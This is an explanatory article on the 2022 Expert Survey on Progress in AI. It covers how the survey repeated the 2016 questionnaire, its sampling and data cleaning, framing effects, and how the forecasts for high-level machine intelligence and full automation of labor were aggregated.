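# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI and how it repeated the 2016 survey

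## What the 2022 survey was

The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a survey of machine learning researchers about when artificial intelligence will match various human abilities and how good or bad the result will be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, collected responses from 12 June to 3 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It contacted researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Almost every question repeated one from a 2016 survey that AI Impacts had helped to run.

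*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2164, about 26 years later than in 2016. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, the same as in 2016, though 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%.

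The questionnaire also asked about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, as well as the causes of past progress and the chance of a sudden acceleration once machines do most research. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of the questions. Most results are therefore based on answers from far fewer than 738 people. The 2060 date comes from 461 usable answers, and the 2164 date from 202.

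### Who ran it and who paid

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun. Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and John Salvatier analysed the data. Stein-Perlman and Grace wrote the web page that first presented the results, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They thank the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for encouraging the project. The fund had planned to pay for the project but did not, because FTX went bankrupt. The 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys together, lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the project's funders.

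Both of these funders support work on the dangers of advanced AI, so the surveyors may have had an incentive to find concern among respondents. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is the surveyors' own account of their incentives, and sceptics need not accept it. They can read the full list of questions and rerun the analysis using the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts put online along with the questions.

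### The 2016 survey and the reason to repeat it

Grace and Salvatier ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. In May and June 2016 they collected answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, who were all authors at the previous year's NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) published the final version, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *Viewpoint* (2018). Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its most awkward finding was that small changes of wording moved the answers by decades. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain medians. When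 people were asked directly when machines would be able to do every task, the median answer was 40 years for an even chance. When they first considered a few particular jobs, and then all jobs, it was 90 years. When the question was instead how likely this was within 20 years, the median was 10% for the direct wording and 0.01% for the wording that began with particular jobs.

An effect of that size makes it very hard to compare surveys that word their questions differently. If a 2022 survey had changed the wording slightly and got a date ten years earlier, nobody could have told whether researchers had changed their minds or the new wording had produced the whole shift.

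Surveys before 2016 gave median dates between 2035 and 2050 for something like human-level AI, while the most similar question in 2016 gave 2057. The later date may partly reflect a stricter definition, rather than growing caution during years of fast progress. The 2016 survey adapted its definition from an earlier survey, which asked about a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2016 version required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace said at the time that the late date surprised her less for that reason.

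A 2019 survey had the same problem. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them individually, which is a strong design for detecting changes of mind. But they also reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts judged much of their data not directly comparable with its own. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, or the 2019 question may have led people to give lower answers.

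AI Impacts made the 2022 survey "as similar to the 2016 one as practical" (Grace, 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*), adding only a couple of new questions. It kept the alternative wordings of the same questions, including those that had produced very different answers. If one wording produces early dates and another produces late ones, neither date deserves much trust as a forecast in either year. But if each wording shifts answers by about the same amount in both years, subtracting one year's answer from the other's largely removes the shift. That condition may not hold, because six years of progress may have changed what researchers picture when they read the word "task", even in an identically worded question.

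### Every task and every job

AI Impacts did not ask about "artificial general intelligence", a phrase with several competing definitions. It used two terms of its own.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine surgeon that outperformed human surgeons at lower cost would therefore count even if no hospital bought it. A machine that needs a human partner does not meet the definition because it is not unaided. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the HLMI dates do not account for the chance that war or another catastrophe stops research.

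Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines that do each one to a higher standard than human workers and at lower cost. The FAOL question included the same instructions about jury service and feasibility, but not the one about scientific activity continuing. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all jobs.

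An occupation can naturally be read as a large, complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones. If so, machines that can do every task can do every job, and HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL. Grace intended "task" to be that broad, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee. Yet respondents in both 2016 and 2022 put HLMI several decades before FAOL. AI Impacts randomly assigned most people the HLMI question and a smaller group the FAOL question, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

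### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts split the respondents at random into two equal groups. It asked one group in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50%, and 90% chance of happening (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the other how likely the event was within 10, 20, and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Each person got the same framing for every question about timing. The fixed-years version of the HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that AI Impacts kept in 2022 so that the answers would stay comparable.

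Logically, the two framings should elicit the same belief. Someone who expects an even chance of HLMI within 40 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is in that time. In 2016, the group asked for years did give a median of 40 years for an even chance, but the group asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% at 40 years. The fixed-years framing produced later forecasts across the 2016 questions, and it did so again in 2022. Grace found that the group asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 29 years away, while the group asked for probabilities put it 46 years away.

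In 2017, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which group was nearer the truth, so they averaged over both. AI Impacts did the same in 2022. Any single HLMI date from the survey therefore averages the answers of two groups, which differed by 17 years because the groups were asked the question in different ways.

### Medians, means and aggregate forecasts

Much of the confusion about the survey comes from mixing up the mean and the median. If five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 55%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the total divided by five, 14%. If the highest answer rose from 55% to 95%, the mean would rise to 22%, but the median would stay at 5%.

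The numbers in this example are invented, but their median and mean match the 2022 survey's actual results for an extremely bad outcome, which were 5% and 14%. Neither figure is more correct than the other, since the median describes a respondent in the middle of the field and the mean also reflects how worried the worried respondents are. Respondents had to divide 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, but the five medians AI Impacts published add up to only 60%, because each one comes from a separate ranking of the answers.

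Dates can't be averaged directly, because a respondent may answer "never". Instead, each person supplied three points, for instance a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The analysts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points to estimate that person's probability by every future year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year to get the aggregate forecast. The headline date is the year in which this forecast reaches 50%, which may differ from the median answer. For HLMI in 2016, the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 45 years, while the median was 40 years among people who named a year directly.

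### From web page to journal article

The results came out in two very different forms, three years apart. On 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed, AI Impacts published the survey's web page and Grace published a short blog post that described the report as preliminary. The page gave 2059 as the HLMI date but no aggregate forecast for FAOL, because nobody had yet analysed those answers. It also listed an account of the changes to the 2016 questions as "forthcoming", and still did when AI Impacts last updated the page on 26 May 2023. By then columnists and reporters at The New York Times, The Economist, Vox and elsewhere had cited the survey. Grace has since described the 2022 blog post as "terse", and suspects in the FAQ that the thin description of the methods helped misunderstandings spread.

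The full peer-reviewed account of the 2022 survey appeared in JAIR in October 2025, in the same paper as the larger 2023 survey. It slightly changed two of the 2022 results. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2060 instead of 2059, and the share of respondents who favoured more priority for safety research is 68% instead of 69%. The forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) matters more, because it was 104 years later than the HLMI forecast. AI Impacts had warned on the web page that leaving out the FAOL answers would make its timeline too early as an overall estimate.

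## What was kept from 2016 and what changed

AI Impacts wanted any difference between the 2016 and 2022 answers to reflect a change in researchers' views, so it had to ask the same questions of the same kind of people, contacted in much the same way. The questions came closest to matching those of 2016, while the people surveyed changed a good deal, mainly because the field had grown so fast.

### Who received the survey

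AI Impacts drew its sample from a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other half went to another group that was running its own survey of the same people. Neither AI Impacts nor Grace and colleagues names the other survey.

Authors were split into the two halves at random, so the split should not have biased the answers, but it halved the number of people AI Impacts could ask. The team looked for email addresses in the conference papers, other public data and the records of the 2016 and 2019 surveys, then wrote to about 4,271 researchers.

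In 2016 the surveyors wrote to all 1,634 people on the two conferences' author list. If the other survey's half in 2022 was as large as AI Impacts' half, the same conferences had about 8,500 reachable authors in 2021, roughly five times as many. In that case, at least four in five of the people eligible for the 2022 survey had not been eligible in 2016.

AI Impacts received 738 responses, including partial ones, from 17% of the people it contacted, compared with 21% in 2016. For comparison, Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and lower rates for longer mailing lists. It predicted a rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. That benchmark fits the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people, better than the 2022 survey, whose list was a fifth as long. A closer comparison may be a 2025 survey of AI researchers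 by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate, according to AI Impacts. So 17% is respectable for this population, but more than 3,500 researchers did not answer, and their views on AI risk may have differed from those of the people who did.

### The invitation, the logos and the payment

People who worry about AI may be more eager than others to answer a survey about its dangers, so AI Impacts kept risk out of the invitation. In its FAQ, AI Impacts quotes the 2023 email, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and says the other years' surveys were very similar. The 2022 email linked to the 2016 survey's Google Scholar page, which does not mention extinction.

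On the equally bland welcome page, AI Impacts introduced the survey as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and asked for best guesses. A respondent who went through the questionnaire's seven parts in order first saw the words "human extinction" in part three, as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Recipients could still guess at the subject from the sender. In 2022 Grace tried different affiliations and logos: the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute (a centre that studied threats to human survival), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit known for warning about advanced AI), AI Impacts itself, and none. Every combination of logos brought in 8–9% of recipients before reminders. The stated affiliations made more difference, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford with the Future of Humanity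 Institute did especially badly. Grace attributes this to noise.

Grace was trying to get more answers and does not present this as a careful experiment. She sent the emails in small batches, changed other parts of the email between them, and concentrated on versions that seemed promising. A large effect would probably have shown up anyway, but a small one could easily have been missed. Equal response rates also don't show whether the logos affected the results. A MIRI logo might have changed the mix of respondents by attracting some worried researchers and putting off the same number of sceptical ones.

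Reminders clearly mattered more than logos, since they roughly doubled the response to its final 17%.

Payment is harder to determine for 2022. AI Impacts says it experimented "over the years" with how much to pay respondents, but the one trial it describes in detail was in October 2023. According to the web page for the next survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team picked two random groups of 1,003 researchers and offered $50 each to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone.

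That result can't be assumed to apply to the earlier survey. AI Impacts mentioned no reward on the 2022 welcome page and told participants that the study "may not benefit you personally". Comparing the overall response rates doesn't show how payment affected participation either. The 2023 survey offered everyone $50 and got a 15% response rate, slightly lower than in 2022, but it also went to authors from four more venues and stayed open for days instead of weeks.

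### How random assignment kept the survey short

The 2022 questionnaire fills 42 pages when printed with every version of every question. AI Impacts told respondents to expect about 15 minutes, and kept the survey that short by giving each person a random selection of the questions.

In part one, most people got the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a smaller group got the longer series of questions about jobs, which ends with full automation of labor (FAOL). Part two covered what might happen soon after HLMI. Everyone got the impact question in part three. Part four had three versions: one on the causes of past progress, one on the respondent's own research area, and one on how the respondent's views compared with those of other researchers. In part five, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do some of the 32 narrow tasks. Part six covered AI safety, and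 the survey ended with questions about the respondents themselves.

The table gives the number of answers behind the main results. The HLMI and FAOL figures count only the answers that survived data cleaning.

| Part | Question | Answers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of HLMI | 461 |
| 1 | Date of FAOL | 202 |
| 2 | Whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct | 386 |
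| 3 | Impact question | 559 |
| 6 | How much priority society should give AI safety research | 263 |
| Near the end | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 |
| Near the end | Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 162 |

The groups were deliberately different sizes. Grace and colleagues, writing about the 2023 survey, explain that they set the size of each group by the importance of the question and by how much a larger sample would help. Some people also answered several related questions. For example, part two had three questions about rapid change after HLMI, which received 339, 371 and 386 answers, or 1,096 in total. Many of the 738 respondents must therefore have received two or all three.

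A small group chosen at random is no more biased than the full set of respondents, but its results are less precise. If half of a group gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way for 559 people and about 8 points for 149. These margins account only for chance in who received the question, not for any difference between the people who took the survey and those who ignored it.

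Random assignment also prevents some questions from influencing the answers to others. Grace and colleagues note that nobody saw more than one of the extinction questions. If one person had answered both, the first number would probably have influenced the second, and most people would have noticed that the risk from losing control of AI cannot exceed the risk from AI as a whole. Using separate groups avoids this influence, but the groups' answers may be inconsistent with each other.

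### Why the impact question has 559 answers

Everyone was supposed to get the impact question in part three, but only 559 of the 738 respondents appear in its results. The other 179 had most likely already quit. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 people, or 73%, finished the 2022 survey, which fits this explanation: most of the people who quit would have done so in the first three parts, and only about 23 afterwards. The 179 are less likely to have skipped the question, because in 2023, at least, the software did not let anyone continue without answering it.

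In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that dropouts can hardly have distorted the results of the 2023 survey, because 95% of respondents reached the end. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, where more than a quarter of respondents did not finish and dropouts could have distorted the results much more.

It is mildly reassuring that parts one and two do not mention extinction, since respondents who left during them were not reacting to that word. But anyone who left after reading the example of human extinction in part three would be missing in the same way.

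### Cleaning the answers

Questions about dates produced the most unusable answers, because each one required three consistent numbers. For example, a 60% chance that a task will be feasible within 10 years is inconsistent with a 30% chance within 20, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The analysts removed 92 inconsistent answers, given by 38 people.

Probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years, may reflect a subtler mistake. They could be a real forecast, or the person could have thought the task was to divide 100% among three periods. The analysts removed such answers only if the same person had elsewhere given probabilities that fell over longer periods, which is impossible and suggested a lasting misunderstanding. This rule removed another 27 answers.

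Grace and colleagues also dropped 79 incomplete answers, 15 without a usable number of years, and 6 without a usable probability. Altogether, they list 219 exclusions among 5,218 answers about dates, or about 4%, so the cleaning rules are unlikely to have affected the main results much.

Some respondents wrote a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years, so the analysts treated any entry between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2022. This would turn an intended answer of 2,500 years into 478, but that hardly affects a forecast whose midpoint is decades away. The analysts also had to convert answers of "never", because the curve-fitting method requires a number. For the 2022 survey, they used the longest time any other respondent had given. For the 2023 survey, they used 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference.

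The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2059 on the original web page to 2060 in the later paper. Grace and colleagues attribute the shift to small changes in the code and improvements in data cleaning. Nobody collected new answers or changed the question.

The paper gives 259 answers on HLMI and 97 on FAOL for 2016, but these counts were made before any exclusions. The number of usable answers therefore grew slightly more than a direct comparison with the 2022 counts of 461 and 202 suggests.

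Grace and colleagues do not report preregistering the 2022 survey. They adopted that safeguard in 2023, when they published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Even so, their freedom in analyzing the 2022 survey was limited, because they had to treat the 2016 and 2022 answers the same way to compare them.

### What AI Impacts kept, edited and added

| Element | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
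|---|---|---|
| Conferences | NeurIPS and ICML, authors from 2015 | Same conferences, authors from 2021 |
| People contacted | All authors (1,634) | A random half (about 4,271) |
| Definitions of HLMI and FAOL | Original wording | Same |
| Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings | Both | Both |
| Time horizons for HLMI in the fixed-years framing | 10, 20 and 40 years, by mistake | Same, on purpose |
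| Impact question | Five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad | Same |
| Narrow tasks | Original descriptions | Minor edits for accuracy; tasks already achieved stay in |
| Extinction questions | None | Two |
| Former respondents | Not applicable | Longer survey with their old questions |

The edits are the least well documented part of the design. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues describe them as "minor edits to task descriptions for updated accuracy". The web page for the 2023 survey links to a full comparison of the editions. According to the preprint, all 32 task questions repeated those of 2016 apart from the minor edits, but the final version of the paper compares the later forecasts with "the 18 tasks asked in 2016". Comparing forecasts for individual tasks across the six years therefore requires more caution than comparing HLMI dates, because the definition of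 HLMI did not change.

AI Impacts clearly edited the survey lightly, since much of the background information in the task descriptions was out of date by 2022. For the task of recognising a new kind of object after seeing a single picture of it, AI Impacts still told respondents that "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples", citing papers from 2015 and 2016. The notes on Atari games, Lego and sorting numbers rely on research of the same age. Respondents in 2022 may have ignored these notes or taken them as a hint that the tasks were still hard. Rewriting the notes would have removed the hint but made the answers less comparable with those from 2016.

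For the same reason, AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including any that its own researchers thought AI could already do. Respondents who believed a task was already feasible had to answer "0 years" or give a 100% chance at every date. Whether AI has achieved a task is a matter of opinion, so removing the tasks that the surveyors considered finished would have imposed their judgment on respondents. It would also have left only the tasks where progress had been slower, and an average over those would have made the 2016 forecasts look too optimistic in hindsight.

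Keeping the mistaken 40-year horizon for HLMI was a similar choice. Correcting it to 50 years would have made it easier to compare HLMI with FAOL within the 2022 survey. But people asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may spread their probabilities differently from people asked about 10, 20 and 40, so the correction could have shifted the HLMI forecast for a reason unrelated to AI.

The extinction questions were the main addition. Grace (2022) explains that the level of badness in the old impact question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". Someone who gave 10% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome might have meant extinction or a terrible but survivable disaster. Rewriting the question to remove the ambiguity would have ended the comparison with 2016. AI Impacts instead kept it and added two separate questions about extinction. These come after all the repeated questions about AI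 in the printed questionnaire, so they had little chance to influence the answers to those questions.

### What the 2019 survey gave up by changing the wording

The 2019 survey drew on a similar group of people to the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Its researchers contacted 2,652 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports the forecasts of 296 of them. But the survey asked different questions, so it can't serve as a third measurement halfway between the other two. AI Impacts avoided this problem in 2022 by reusing questions from 2016.

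The 2019 team reworded many of the questions, and its new definition of HLMI affected the question about impact as well as the one about dates. The impact question asks people to imagine that HLMI exists and judge the consequences, so changing the definition changes the future they are judging. The five outcomes in the 2019 version, as Grace and colleagues quote them, have the same labels as in 2022, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", but AI Impacts calls the question "similar but non-identical".

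A clearer definition may produce better forecasts, and a researcher who only wanted the best estimate for 2019 might well have changed the question to include one. But changing the wording makes it harder to tell how opinion has moved since 2016. The 2019 team could have preserved that comparison by giving a random half of its respondents the 2016 wording. The difference between the halves would then have measured the effect of the new wording directly.

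Some of the repeated questions refer to the present, so the same answer could mean different things in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If safety research had more support by 2022, a respondent who answered "more" in both years was asking for a higher level the second time. The questions on the causes of progress refer to "the past decade", which began six years later in the second survey. Someone who expected HLMI "in 40 years" on both occasions had moved the date from 2056 to 2062.

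### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts also set up a matched panel to follow individual researchers over time. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, whether or not they had published at the two conferences in 2021. Some of these people were also in the random half of 2021 authors, so their answers could count toward both groups.

Ordinary random assignment would have undermined such a panel, because many respondents would have had no 2016 answer to compare with their new one. In 2022 about three in ten respondents got the FAOL question, and half of those got each framing. A researcher who answered FAOL in the fixed-years framing in 2016 would therefore have had only about a 15% chance of getting the same question and framing again.

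AI Impacts gave former respondents the same questions they had received before. This should not have biased the main survey, because their original questions had also been assigned at random. Their slightly longer questionnaire included extra questions that matched some from 2019. At least for these respondents, AI Impacts could compare answers with those from 2019 without changes in wording affecting the comparison.

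The panel was bound to be small because only 352 people answered the 2016 survey, and they were randomly assigned different questions. For example, at most 97 panel members could have an earlier answer about FAOL. Panel members are also unusual in their willingness to take a long survey about the future of AI more than once, so their views may have changed differently from those of colleagues who answered once or never.

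### What a repeated survey can detect

The main comparison between 2016 and 2022 can show that machine learning researchers' answers changed as a group, if the change is large enough. Grace and colleagues received 167 answers to the question on safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With groups of that size, a share near one half has to move by about 10 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Smaller shifts in opinion may have gone undetected.

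The group's average answer can change even if nobody changes their mind. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. If people who had studied in Asia made up a larger share of respondents in 2022 than in 2016, that alone would have moved the average date earlier. At least four in five eligible authors were new since 2016, so such effects could be substantial. The matched panel removes them by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones, but it provides little information about the newcomers, who were most of the field by 2022.

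Neither comparison can establish why opinions changed, because new AI systems, news coverage and public argument about risk all reached researchers during the six years between the surveys. AI Impacts included an optional box after most groups of questions, asking respondents "which considerations were important" to their answers. Their responses may explain why they expected HLMI in 30 years, but most had no 2016 forecast of their own to compare it with, and even the panel members may not have remembered theirs.

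## When machines could do every task or every job

Researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but their forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 26 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. The table gives the years for all three surveys from Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
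|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT. Its forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and its forecast year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 48 years earlier. It also had nearly four times as many usable answers to each question, with 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

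### How three answers become a year

These years come from a calculation that Grace and colleagues described in 2017 and AI Impacts used again in 2022. None of them is an individual respondent's answer.

The analysts first fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and rises smoothly towards 100%. Its shape and how far it stretches into the future are each set by one number. The analysts chose these numbers by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities as small as possible. The headline year is the one in which the average of these curves reaches 50%.

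Suppose only two people answered, and both have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve. An exponential curve describes an event that has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. The probability that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait. One person's curve has an average wait of 20 years and reaches 50% after about 14 years (20 × ln 2). The other's has an average wait of 150 years and reaches 50% after about 104 years.

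| Years from now | Person with a 20-year average wait | Person with a 150-year average wait | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| 33 | 81% | 20% | 50% |
| 104 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 241 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 33 years, which is neither person's own 50% date and is much earlier than 59 years, the midpoint between those dates. The low end of the curve mostly reflects the person who expects the event soon, and the high end mostly reflects the person who expects it late. The same is true with hundreds of respondents, so the 10% years in the first table depend heavily on those who expect machines to succeed soonest.

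Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and showed that averaging the years gives a misleading result. Among people who answered in years, the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70, because the analysts had entered "never" as 100 million years. Averaging probabilities avoids this distortion, since a person who answers "never" adds 0% to every year.

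### Why "eight years shorter" and "one year earlier" are the same result

In the first write-up of the 2022 results, AI Impacts described the HLMI timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, measuring from the year of each survey to the year with an even chance of HLMI. The 2016 estimate was 45 years, which gave 2061. The 2022 estimate was 36.6 years, which AI Impacts rounded to 37 and reported as 2059.

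Six of those eight years passed between the surveys. The other two came from a change in the forecast date, which shrank to one year when the date was later corrected from 2059 to 2060.

That correction moved the date by one year, from 2059 to 2060, as much as the date had changed in the six years between the surveys. Grace and colleagues still give the 2022 wait as 37 years in one passage of the paper, so the actual adjustment may have been only a fraction of a year, enough to change the rounded date.

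A change of one or two years is too small to interpret. Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that the 2016 forecast was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Because the groups' forecasts differed so much, a modest change in who answered could easily move the combined date by more than a year. The safest reading is that the forecast date did not change, as one would expect if AI had progressed about as fast as researchers anticipated in 2016.

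The year by which the forecast gave a 10% chance moved from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in the 2022 survey. Because the surveys were six years apart, the wait still fell from nine years to seven. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates narrowed from 36 years to 31.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2022, the group asked for years (the fixed-probabilities framing) put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2051, 29 years away. The group asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) put it at 2068, 46 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the HLMI date between any two of the surveys, including the 13-year drop in 2023.

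The 2016 survey showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues' regression on the individual forecasts, which controlled for region, gender, seniority and citations, implies that the fixed-probabilities group expected to wait about 29% less time for HLMI than the fixed-years group. In the combined forecasts, the fixed-probabilities group's wait was 37% shorter in 2022 and 50% shorter in 2023, when it was 17 years compared with 34.

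The two framings gave dates 17 years apart in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the wait each group predicted fell by 12 years from one survey to the next. Because the effect of wording stayed about the same, it cancels out when the surveys are compared, so the fall doesn't depend on which framing is better. The 2022 date, however, is 2051 under one framing and 2068 under the other.

### The forecast for every job

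The 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues gives two different years for the 2016 forecast of full automation of labor (FAOL), 2136 in the text and 2138 in the table. The later year matches the main text of the original 2017 paper, which gives a 50% chance of FAOL within 122 years of 2016. The 2017 abstract rounds this to 120 years, which is probably where 2136 came from.

For FAOL, unlike HLMI, the predicted wait and date moved in the same direction between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The wait for a 50% chance rose from 122 years to 142, and the date moved from 2138 to 2164. The wait for a 10% chance rose from 20 years to 28, and the date from 2036 to 2050. Taken at face value, these forecasts mean that researchers in 2022 thought full automation was further away than those in 2016 had.

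Chance could plausibly account for much or all of the 26-year delay in the 50% date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2022 forecast climbs from 10% in 2050 to 50% in 2164, or about a third of a percentage point per year, so lowering the average probability by nine points is enough to push the 50% date back by 26 years. The comparison also rests on at most 97 usable answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The HLMI forecast is more reliable because it has more answers behind it and its curve rises about four times as fast.

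The FAOL date also depends on extrapolating far into the future. People in the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and the probabilities for later years come from a curve fitted to those answers. In the 2023 data, their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve that closely matches those three numbers reaches 50% after about 160 years, more than three times the longest period in the question. The 50% date for a typical person in this group therefore comes from the choice of curve rather than from the person's own judgment about years that distant.

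The first headline date in 2022 left out the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), "biasedly" as Grace put it in the launch post, and AI Impacts warned that the omission made the date too early. The later analysis supported this warning, since applying the same averaging method to both questions would have given a date between 2060 and 2164.

### Truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers

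Respondents gave dates for four jobs before giving one for FAOL. In 2016, they gave an even chance of automating truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The forecasts for these three jobs were later in both 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for the fourth, AI researchers, was earlier.

The 2022 respondents expected machines to take over AI research sooner than the 2016 respondents did, but expected full automation of labor (FAOL) later. These forecasts are compatible because FAOL depends on the last job machines become able to do, so AI research could be automated sooner without changing the FAOL date. The samples were small, since only people in the FAOL group received these questions.

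AI Impacts published the plain medians for 2016, which show how the answers to the separate questions fit together. The first column of figures comes from respondents who gave years, and the others from respondents who gave probabilities.

| 2016 survey, median answers | Years until an even chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
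| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| A job the respondent expected to be among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| All jobs (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

Whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities mattered much more for the jobs that seemed hardest to automate. For truck drivers, the difference almost disappeared at the midpoint. People who gave years put an even chance 10 years away, and people who gave probabilities put the chance within 10 years at 50%. For surgeons, the first group put an even chance 30 years away and the second put it 50 years away. For AI researchers, the first group put an even chance 50 years away, while the second gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. Respondents seem to have had a much more definite view about the replacement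 of truck drivers than about their own.

The HLMI row is inconsistent with the others. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do AI research, yet the median forecast was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for the job of AI researcher.

### Why the two dates are a century apart

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 77 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Logically, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the wording or the surrounding questions must have produced most of the gap.

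The gap already appears in the near-term forecasts. In 2022, respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within seven years and FAOL a 10% chance within 28. Across the three surveys, the forecast wait for FAOL was between two and four times as long as for HLMI, at both the 10% and the 50% mark. A good explanation of the gap therefore has to apply to the next couple of decades as well as to the 22nd century.

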